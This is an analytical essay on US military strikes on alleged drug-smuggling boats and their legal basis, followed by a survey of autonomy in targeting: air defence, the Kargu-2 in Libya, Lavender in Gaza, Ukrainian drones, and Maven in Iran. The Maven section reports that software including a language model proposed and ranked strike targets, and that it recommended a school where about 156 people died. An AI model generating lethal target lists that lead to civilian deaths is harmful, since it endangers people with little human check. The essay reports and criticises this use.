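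These killings fall outside Banka and Quinn's definition of targeted killing, and are closer to signature strikes, because nobody selects the victims as individuals. But the government now uses the argument it developed for killing members of al-Qaeda to defend killing people suspected of an ordinary crime.

By 4 December 2025 the strikes had destroyed 23 vessels and killed 87 people, according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law. By late April 2026 there had been at least 54 strikes, more than George W. Bush ordered in Pakistan in eight years. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) gives a toll of at least 249 people and 81 vessels by 1 December 2026. The Associated Press count is slightly lower, at least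 248 deaths even after a further strike on 5 December, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). Deaths fell from almost thirty a month in the first three months to fewer than ten a month in the autumn of 2026.

### Who was on the boats

The military announces its strikes on social media, often with a short, edited video. After an attack that killed six people on 30 November 2026, Southern Command, which runs US military operations in Latin America, wrote that "confirmed intelligence" had shown the boat was trafficking drugs. It called the dead "narco-terrorists" but did not give their names, their nationalities or the exact location of the strike, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026).

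The government may have known little more about the people it killed than it published. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that officials did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. Pentagon officials told members of Congress that they had to show only that a person was connected to a designated group, even if the connection was "as much as three hops away" from a known member. A hop is one link in a chain of contacts, so this could include a man whose cousin's employer knows a known member.

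Coast Guard interdiction, the older method, produces better evidence than missile strikes. The US Coast Guard stops suspected smugglers, searches the boat, seizes the cargo and detains the crew, and it may use force only in limited circumstances. It was still doing this in 2025, with record seizures. Arrested suspects can be identified and can contest the charges in court, but a missile usually kills the suspects and destroys the evidence.

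Relatives have identified some of the dead. Two families from Trinidad and Tobago are suing the US government over a strike that killed their loved ones, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*. They filed *Burnley v. United States* in Massachusetts in January 2026.

### The al-Qaeda argument, applied to cartels

Hegseth called the cartels "the 'Al Qaeda' of our hemisphere" and promised to hunt their members the same way. The administration's notices to Congress follow that model closely.

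| Element | Argument built after 2001 | Argument for the boat strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | The attacks of 11 September | Drug trafficking itself |
| Armed conflict | With al-Qaeda and "associated forces" | With cartels that the notices do not name |
| Authority | A vote in Congress, which later presidents stretched | The president's own constitutional powers |
| Who may be killed | Members of the enemy group | "Unlawful combatants" linked to a designated group |
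| Other states | "Unwilling or unable" to stop the group | The same phrase, for boats in international waters |
| Capture | Under Obama's rules, had to be infeasible | Possible, but officials say it does not stop the trade |

The claim that trafficking is an armed attack is the weakest part of the theory. The United States has long accepted a lower threshold than the International Court of Justice, treating any use of force as an armed attack. Even by that standard, an armed attack requires force, which normally means physical coercion by military means. The number of deaths alone doesn't make trafficking an armed attack, because the right of self-defence also depends on how the harm comes about. Otherwise a government could bomb a foreign factory whose faulty medicine had killed its citizens. In his letter to Congress, Trump blamed the cartels for tens of thousands of deaths, and drugs do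 kill far more Americans than terrorists do.

The facts also don't fit the theory behind the strikes well. Fentanyl, which causes most American overdose deaths, enters mainly over land from Mexico. According to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels*, the boats in the Caribbean mostly carried Colombian cocaine bound for Europe. The main cocaine route to the United States runs up the Pacific coast, so the later strikes there do target the trade that supplies the United States.

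Some of the cartels might be organised enough to count as parties to an armed conflict. One boat allegedly belonged to the National Liberation Army, a Colombian insurgent force, and some Mexican cartels attack with armed drones. But American intelligence agencies concluded in April 2025 that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang on the terrorist list, was a decentralised collection of small criminal cells.

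The government will find it much harder to show that the cartels' violence against the United States is intense enough to count as an armed conflict. The notice to Congress relied on the cumulative effects of hostile acts against Americans and against "friendly foreign nations". A cartel's battles with Mexican soldiers may amount to an armed conflict in Mexico, but they do not put the United States at war. Bush's war on al-Qaeda, however far he stretched it, began with a mass attack on American cities and fighting in Afghanistan.

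Even in a war, the crews would probably be civilians. Under the ICRC's test, a man who only raises money for an armed group keeps his protection from attack, and a hired boatman is no more involved in the fighting. The Justice Department apparently tried to avoid this problem in a secret legal memo. Officials told The Intercept (2025) that the memo treats the drugs as the lawful target because their sale funds the cartels. On that reasoning, the crew are bystanders, and the military would have to weigh their lives against the value of the cargo. Yet the notices call the smugglers combatants, and Trump said of people who bring drugs into the United States, "We're going to kill them."

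The "unwilling or unable" argument concerns attacks on another state's territory, so it is irrelevant to strikes in international waters, which no state controls. The case report suggests that the phrase may have been included to prepare for attacks on land, in Venezuela or Colombia.

American forces soon attacked Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro, whom Trump accused of leading a cartel. In the title of its memo on the operation, the Justice Department described it as support for "Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela". The United States therefore treated the alleged cartel leader as a criminal suspect to capture and prosecute, while it killed alleged smugglers as enemies in a war.

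### The survivors of the first strike

In late November 2025 The Washington Post reported that in the campaign's first attack, the military had fired a second time and killed two men clinging to the burning wreck. Officials then confirmed that American forces had struck again to kill survivors, according to The Washington Times (2025). The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the strike complied with the law of armed conflict.

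That defence is hard to sustain even if there was a war, because humanitarian law forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who are not fighting. Some members of Congress who watched the video suggested that the men were shirtless and unarmed, had no radio, and had waved their arms before they died. If the cargo was the real target, the military would have to show that enough of it remained on the wreck to justify killing the men.

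Many critics called the second strike a war crime. In *Operation Southern Spear*, published by Just Security, Michael Schmitt and his co-authors argue that this is legally wrong because there can be no war crimes without a war. On their view, the ordinary law on killing applies to every strike. Condemning only the second strike is also a political concession, because it implicitly accepts the government's claim that the first was lawful.

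### Congress

Trump, unlike Bush in 2001, did not ask Congress to authorise the use of force. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that if the Justice Department's opinion was as broad as it seemed, the president alone could wage "a war far broader than what Congress authorized" after 11 September.

Senators Tim Kaine and Adam Schiff proposed a resolution to end the campaign, but the Senate rejected it 51 to 48 on 8 October 2025. Two Republicans voted for it and one Democrat voted against it. Rand Paul, one of the few Republicans to object to the strikes, called them "extrajudicial killings".

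The War Powers Resolution gives a president sixty days to obtain congressional approval once American forces enter hostilities. As that period ran out, the administration told Congress that the law did not apply because the strikes did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'". The Obama administration faced a similar dispute over its 2011 air campaign in Libya. The Trump administration's position does not strictly contradict its claim that the strikes are part of an armed conflict, because "hostilities" and "armed conflict" are terms from different laws. But it is hard to see how attacks intense enough to suspend the peacetime ban on killing could be too minor to need a vote.

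### A public campaign with a secret legal basis

The early drone programme was quasi-secret, but the president and his defence secretary have publicised the killings in the boat strikes while keeping the legal opinion secret.

The opinion comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice normally binds the executive branch. It is dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike, although a Pentagon lawyer testified that it recorded the view of a working group from several agencies. It reportedly says that personnel who take part will not face prosecution. Representative Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who had seen it, said such an opinion "feels sufficient to tick the box for military officers". An officer with doubts would also have had reason to keep quiet. Lawyers who questioned the strikes were reportedly "steamrolled or sidestepped", and an executive order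 in February 2025 had made the president's and attorney general's views of the law binding on all federal employees.

After repeated requests, the administration let members of Congress read the memo. Kaine found "critical errors" in it, including misquoted documents from the time of the Constitution. Another senator said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican who also read it, said the strikes were "completely authorized".

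The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued for its release. Their brief, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026), relied on the case that had forced the government to release the memorandum on killing Anwar al-Awlaki. In that case, an appeals court held that the government could not cite a legal opinion as authority while keeping it secret. The Pentagon lawyer, however, had reminded senators that the Obama administration had also kept its legal basis secret.

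On 30 September 2026 Engelmayer ruled partly for the plaintiffs, finding that the Pentagon had adopted the memo as its "working law". That finding removed two of the grounds for secrecy. But the memo might still be protected as confidential advice to the president, depending on how widely officials had shared it, so he ordered the government to list for him everyone who had seen it. The government asked him to withdraw the order, and on 27 October he refused, calling its arguments "baseless". The memo was still secret on 21 November, when *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* (Kalmbacher, 2026) covered the plaintiffs' latest filing.

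The administration has published faster when it chose to, releasing a redacted version of its Venezuela memo on 13 January 2026 (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). That makes it harder to believe that secrecy about the boats protects only military operations.

Senators obtained the al-Awlaki memoranda by holding up the judicial nomination of someone who had helped write them. They had a similar opportunity in November 2026, because Trump had nominated T. Elliot Gaiser to be a judge. *On the Gaiser Nomination* (Fidell and Lepper, 2026) opposed the appointment because Gaiser had been the administration's chief source of legal advice justifying the boat strikes and the war with Iran.

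### Allies object

Many governments that had kept quiet about strikes on Islamic State objected to the boat strikes. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that drug trafficking was a matter for law enforcement and called on the United States to stop. China raised the crews' right to life at the Security Council. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, rejected the attacks. President Gustavo Petro of Colombia accused American officials of murder, and Trump then halted aid to Colombia.

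American allies also criticized the strikes. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the operations "violate international law", and the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, found no legal justification for them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied, "I don't think the European Union gets to decide what international law is."

In November 2025 Britain suspended some intelligence sharing with the United States over the strikes, and Petro ordered Colombia's agencies to do the same. The Netherlands had curtailed its sharing the month before, citing human rights. Britain had adopted much of the American argument for targeted killing when it killed Reyaad Khan in 2015, so its refusal to help with the boat strikes is good evidence that allies had accepted the killing of terrorists but not of dangerous people in general.

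The strikes continued despite the refusal. A few months later, a French government spokesperson welcomed the death of Ali Khamenei, so the refusal did not signal a broader return to the old norm. France condemned killing unknown smugglers more firmly than killing a head of state, whose record made him much harder to defend.

Another government could easily adapt the American argument by calling a criminal group terrorists, adding up the deaths the group's trade had caused and declaring that the total amounted to an attack. Harrison warned that the same logic would cover a group of any size that sells drugs in the United States. It would also apply to products other than drugs. By the reasoning Erdoğan used in 2019, a country that kills smugglers on this basis has conceded the same right to every other country.

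The policy of killing drug suspects also has an older precedent in the Philippines, where Rodrigo Duterte authorised such killings as president. Trump praised his campaign in 2017. Police arrested Duterte in March 2025, after he had left office, and he now faces charges of crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court.

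## How autonomy has entered targeting: air defence, Libya, Gaza and Ukraine

In the boat strikes, the military often did not know whom it was killing, but people still chose the boats. In other kinds of attack, machines have taken over parts of that work. An attack has five steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding to attack it, bringing the weapon to it, and being able to stop if the situation changes. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) has a similar list of "critical functions": identification, tracking, prioritisation, selection and engagement. It leaves out stopping, which is the main reason to have a person supervise a weapon.

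The third step determines whether a weapon is autonomous. A drone that flies itself across a border but waits for permission to fire is not an autonomous weapon. The table covers four much-discussed cases and the Maven software that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

| Case | Find | Identify | Decide | Strike | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence in automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine, within limits people set | Machine | A person, within seconds |
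| Kargu-2 in Libya, if it worked as UN experts described | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Probably nobody |
| Israeli software in Gaza | Machine and analysts | Machine proposes | A person, reportedly in about 20 seconds | Aircrew | A person |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | A person | A person | A person | Machine, at the end | Nobody, once the link is lost |
| Maven in Iran | Machine and analysts | Machine proposes | A person | Crews with guided weapons | A person |

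### Air defence

Armed forces have delegated more to machines, and for longer, in air defence than in any other area. In the 1970s, navies worried that their defences reacted too slowly to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, describe the guns and missiles that manufacturers built in response. Many are still in service in upgraded versions. At least 89 militaries now operate air defence systems of some kind.

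An air defence system's radar detects an object, and a computer works out its speed and course. The computer checks whether the object is inside a zone where the system may fire and whether it answers a radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft. If there are several threats, it ranks them. In manual mode, an operator must authorise the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the operator intervenes. Several short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds from detection to firing. The Russian S-400, a long-range system, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

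Bode and Watts examined four systems that brought down the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis system, destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. A Buk missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, hours after Iran fired missiles at American troops in retaliation for Soleimani's death. The fourth system, the American Patriot, destroyed a British Tornado and an American F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. Patriot batteries fired in only 11 engagements in that campaign, two of them against their own side.

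The Tornado case is the clearest example of a crew acting on a machine's mistake. The Patriot system classified the jet as an Iraqi missile, the jet did not answer the identification signal, and the Patriot crew launched. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for many years, found that operators had few opportunities to influence the system's choice of target.

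### Bode's account of human control

Bode bases her account of how practice lowered the standard of human control on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, close study of the four that shot down the wrong aircraft, expert interviews from 2017 to 2020, and her own observation of the UN talks on autonomous weapons from 2017 to 2021. She concludes that operators have gone from controlling these systems to supervising them. They still formally make the final decision, but they no longer have a full picture of the situation or understand how the software selects targets. Designers, trainers and crews came to see this smaller role as normal and then as appropriate.

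No government proposed the change in public, and it was well advanced when the UN talks began in 2014. Bode found that delegates there ignored existing systems, treated autonomy as a problem for the future, or cited the older systems as examples of good control. In November 2014, a British minister told Parliament that a person has to authorise weapons release even for Phalanx, a ship's gun with an automatic mode. "Authorise" could mean approving each shot or just switching the gun to automatic.

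Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A six-second response time measures only what a machine can do, so it does not show what officers think is right. Bode told the European Research Council that failures made people more willing to talk and produced more reports, so the best-documented cases are the ones that went wrong. In at least two of the three airliner disasters, people seem to have made the fatal judgement themselves. The Pentagon's investigation found that the *Vincennes*'s computer had correctly tracked Flight 655 as climbing, while sailors reported during a battle that it was descending. The Iranian air-defence crew was probably operating in manual mode. It had about ten seconds to interpret its radar and could not reach its superiors.

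Bode and Watts reply that blaming "human error" hides how the technology sets the pace and leaves operators with an impossible job. Their reply is fair, but it implies that the problem is speed as much as autonomy.

The Patriot case also suggests that human control can be restored. After its missiles killed allied and American airmen in 2003, the army required crews to get permission from air force controllers before firing. Hawley thought this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a call, but the army accepted that drawback. It changed the rule internally, which fits Bode's claim that these standards change without public debate, although this time they became stricter.

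Critics also object that shooting down missiles is a poor guide to attacking people. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition seeking a ban, wrote that systems such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, target munitions and can be overridden. Almost nothing civilian has the speed and course of an incoming missile, whereas a fighter in a market is hard to tell from the civilians there. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* lists some weapons outside air defence, including South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun. The gun detects people near the border with North Korea, but public accounts differ on whether it can fire without a soldier's approval.

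A state that uses Phalanx has not accepted machines that choose human targets, but this objection leaves Bode's point about supervision unanswered. If officers already regard having a few seconds to press a button as human control, they may apply the same standard to a weapon aimed at people.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. In March 2021 a panel of UN experts reported on fighting in Libya the previous year, when the Turkish-backed government drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces. The experts wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. They added that these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". News outlets around the world soon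 reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

The panel did not establish that. It described what the weapon was programmed to do but gave no evidence that anyone had used the autonomous mode in a particular attack. Its key sentence groups the Kargu-2 with ordinary drones and other munitions and describes them all as having "remotely engaged" the convoys, which could mean that operators were flying them. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. STM later said that an operator has to approve every attack.

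The gap exists because the panel was investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Libya, so it only had to show that the weapon was there. An autonomous attack may well have happened, but outsiders would have trouble proving it. A wreck looks the same whether an operator or the software chose the target, so investigators would need the weapon's internal records or a witness from the crew.

### Israeli software in Gaza

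The Israeli software is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each attack. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call in April 2024. They described a program called Lavender, which scored almost every adult in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. A separate program, the Gospel, recommended buildings, and a third alerted officers when a marked man entered his home.

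One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was a man. At that rate, a single officer working without a break could approve all 37,000 in under nine days. The sources said the army allowed widespread use of the program after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Two sources said officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

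The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that he met the legal definition. This is partly compatible with the journalist's account, because a database that combines sources can still produce a ranking, and a requirement for independent examination doesn't set how long the examination must last. But the two accounts contradict each other on how much time officers actually spent. The journalist's witnesses are anonymous, and the army holds the records that could show which account is right.

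The 90 per cent figure measures how often a man was correctly identified as connected to an armed group. That fits Israel's 2015 membership test but not the Supreme Court's 2006 test of conduct, under which the error rate would be higher. If the officers' account is accurate, a 20-second look could not have met the court's demand for thoroughly verified information about anyone on the list.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine and Russia

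In Ukraine, the pressure to automate came from jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by video, and the radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres because the enemy jams it or the drone drops behind a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software then keeps the camera on that vehicle and steers the drone into it.

The pilot has found, identified and chosen the target, so the machine takes over only the strike. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian munitions were using force without human approval in this final stage. If the pilot had already chosen the target, this was terminal guidance, but a drone that was still searching for one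 would be much closer to an autonomous weapon.

Some drones reportedly search for targets themselves. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked on its own on a small scale. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could find and select targets by itself. Saker had a product to sell, and Ukraine wanted tighter controls on the foreign electronics in Russian weapons, so their claims are better evidence of what the drones can do than of how often they operate this way.

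Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Nobody can jam the cable, and it lets the pilot see and steer until impact. In March 2026, a Ukrainian drone developer interviewed by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* was still discussing the dangers of "semi-autonomous warfare". The public evidence supports that description better than claims of fully autonomous forces.

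### Maven and the war against Iran

The American military's main targeting software grew out of its drone programme. Drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to search it by computer. Google withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role, and the data company Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early attack during the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men. A third, known as Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

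By the time American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in February 2026, the software did much more. The Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, drawing on *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*, reports that the system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. It also recommended weapons and helped assess whether a strike had a legal basis. A person still made the final decision, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*.

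American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but each review did not take 86 seconds, because many officers worked at once and had presumably prepared some targets before the war. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that three weeks later the pace was still 300 to 500 targets a day. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing the target to displaying it on a map.

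One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. The building had reportedly once been part of a military complex. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Its investigation, summarised by Kalinin (2026) for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, blamed the software, outdated data and old satellite images.

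David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a human decision alone would not have been a real check. If the military's data still listed the school as a barracks, an officer who consulted the same data would have approved the attack, thinking the target was a barracks. Only a different source, such as a recent photograph of the playground, could have exposed the mistake.

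By September, US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. After the Patriot shoot-downs killed people by mistake in 2003, the army made crews ask another person for permission, whereas part of the response to Minab was more software. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that such tools are becoming normal and may displace human thought in the pursuit of speed, and the overhaul is consistent with that warning. More software could still be the right remedy if it catches old data that a tired analyst would miss.

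### From target lists to machine selection

Suppose officials in state A choose Daro, the imaginary planner of bombings, as a target and put him on a list. Software could then search for his phone or face, and a drone could one day attack when it finds a match.

A signature strike is easier to automate fully, because the crew is already applying a rule about behaviour. A programmer could write that rule into software, which could then apply it to a whole country at once. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender combined the two methods by applying a pattern to a whole population and producing a list of names. To a busy officer, a name on that list may look the same as one that a committee had debated, even though no official proposed it.

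The data collected for targeted killing also made automation attractive. Bode describes how the US Air Force relied on many analysts to process the sensor data behind its drone strikes, and stored that data in separate systems. It wanted to combine the data so that software could look for patterns that people cannot see.

This link between targeted killing and autonomous weapons fails in two respects. First, armies developed automatic air defence and terminal guidance in response to fast missiles and jamming, and would have done so even if no state had ever killed a named person by drone. Second, the legal defence of targeted killing depends on people examining each target individually. A government that let a weapon choose its own human targets would give up that argument, which is probably one reason American and Israeli officials insist that a person approves every strike. Targeted killing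 is therefore more likely to make human approval quicker and less meaningful than to end it openly.

### A forecast from 2017

Haas and Fischer, of ETH Zurich, noted that Western militaries already planned to win wars by striking an enemy's leaders and other critical points. In their view, using autonomous aircraft within such plans could spread targeted killing beyond counterterrorism and further weaken the rules on the use of force, including between states. They doubted that international regulation would prevent this, and thought leaders' insistence on central control might reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

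The forecast that targeted killing would spread beyond counterterrorism was right, as the killings of Soleimani and Khamenei show. So far, it has been wrong that autonomous aircraft would cause the spread, since people piloted both the drone that killed Soleimani and the jets that attacked Khamenei. O'Connor includes Khamenei among the targets that American and Israeli forces struck with Maven's help. Software may have helped to process the CIA's intelligence about him, but nobody has shown that it selected him.

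The prediction that norms between states would weaken also looks correct, although the loud objections to Khamenei's killing show that many governments still defend the old rule. The prediction about regulation is harder to judge. The Geneva talks had produced no treaty when Khamenei died, so regulation did not prevent the killing. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered it, so the events do not show whether such a treaty could work.

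Central control has weakened the most. In 2017, Haas and Fischer saw signs that Trump was loosening Obama's tight procedures. Israel went further by giving its army standing authority to kill senior Iranian officials. Politicians made both changes, and neither required autonomous weapons.

### Precision and dispassion

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines could spare civilians because they do not panic, tire or want revenge, and can hold fire at the risk of their own destruction. The shooting down of the Ukrainian airliner over Tehran gives this argument some support. Analysts thought that a frightened and perhaps badly trained air defence crew had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts note that the two fly so differently that the Tor-M1 system's own software would not have classified the airliner as a cruise missile. Software might therefore have spared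 the plane, although according to one description the Tor-M1 automatically targets anything it does not recognise as friendly.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes a legal version of the case, arguing that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the rule on distinguishing fighters from civilians, which forbids targeting civilians and attacking indiscriminately. Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can keep control by setting limits in advance. A commander could, for example, release a weapon that attacks only tanks, in one stretch of desert, for one hour. The commander would remain responsible even though nobody watched the attack. This works well where civilians are absent and targets look distinctive, but those conditions rarely hold in the towns where most targeted killings happen.

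So far, there is little evidence that software has made strikes safer. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi's companion article on Somalia, compares the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after, using records from the monitoring group Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153 between the two periods, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes, since deaths per strike rose by only about a third.

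Maven may not have caused that smaller rise either. Shortly before the software arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules on protecting civilians. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures don't support the claim that Maven saved civilian lives, though they also can't establish that it caused more civilian deaths.

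Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, raise objections to autonomous weapons that better accuracy would not resolve. They compare these weapons with earlier systematic killing in colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, in which perpetrators sorted people into categories, spread responsibility across an organisation and killed without strong feeling. They think autonomous weapons inherently share these features, because software must reduce people to data before it can select them. In their view, victims become objects and operators lose their sense of responsibility. They also see a lack of emotion as a danger, because emotion can make a soldier hesitate to shoot. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) extends the argument, warning that people who no longer make decisions about killing may lose the ability to make them well.

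The historical comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument. The organisers of a genocide used bureaucracy to kill people who had done nothing, and a machine that targets tanks resembles that bureaucracy only in being systematic. Human officials can sort people into categories and spread responsibility without any software, as they did in signature strikes. But the objection fits Lavender closely, at least as the officers described it. A score determined whether a man became a target, someone briefly checked that the target was male, and each person involved could believe that the real judgement had been made elsewhere.

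Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. The Pentagon had still not published its own inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab almost nine months later.

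## The limits proposed for autonomous weapons, and who accepts them

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and some governments, the Red Cross and campaign groups have proposed absolute limits on them. Almost everyone in these discussions agrees that people must stay in control, but the proposals would forbid very different things.

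Suppose an army releases a drone over a marked area of four square kilometres for three hours. The drone uses software to find people carrying rifles and attacks anyone it finds. An officer chose the area, the time and the description of the target, and can call the drone back, but nobody looks at the people before it attacks them. Most of them may be enemy fighters, but one may be a farmer guarding his sheep, and another a soldier walking over to surrender with his rifle above his head.

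### The proposed bans, applied to one drone

The ICRC proposed wording for limits on autonomous weapons in *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That group, made up of experts from states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), had been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) contains the draft prohibitions as of that December. The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and any that their users cannot meaningfully control. China proposed a much narrower ban in 2022, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) summarises.

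| Who proposed it | What it would prohibit | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with people as their target profile | Forbidden everywhere |
| ICRC | Attacks on anything except "military objectives by nature" | Forbidden everywhere |
| ICRC and the experts' draft | Use of weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires | Forbidden in a village, perhaps not on an emptied front line |
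| Stop Killer Robots | Weapons that target people, or that nobody meaningfully controls | Forbidden everywhere |
| Experts' draft | Weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law | Allowed if it has any lawful use |
| China | Weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and evolving beyond control, all at once | Allowed |

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people takes its main phrase from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A surrendering soldier is a particular problem because he still has his rifle and so matches the weapon's target profile. The ban would cover use as well as design, so an army could not buy a drone designed to attack tanks and set it to look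 for people. The ICRC also fears that such weapons would spread to armed groups and to police forces, which are allowed to kill only as a last resort.

Its second proposal would limit autonomous weapons to attacking things that are military by their nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. Unlike a tank, the bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and a weapon programmed to find it might strike after it has gone back to carrying ordinary passengers.

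Whether the ban on unpredictable effects forbids the drone depends on where the officer uses it. On a front line that civilians left months ago, he could reasonably expect anyone with a rifle to be a soldier, but not in a region where farmers routinely carry guns. Even on the front line, he cannot know in advance who will try to surrender, so a strict reading of the ban might forbid the drone there too.

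China's criteria would allow the drone because the officer can call it back. They would also allow a drone that nobody could stop, as long as its software did not change its own behaviour after launch. A weapon that met all five conditions would be so reckless to use that few armies would want it. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that the threshold does not cover many of the capabilities China is developing.

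### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the members of the CCW told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or in voluntary guidelines. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft for two and a half years, and the group adopted the result by consensus on 4 September 2026.

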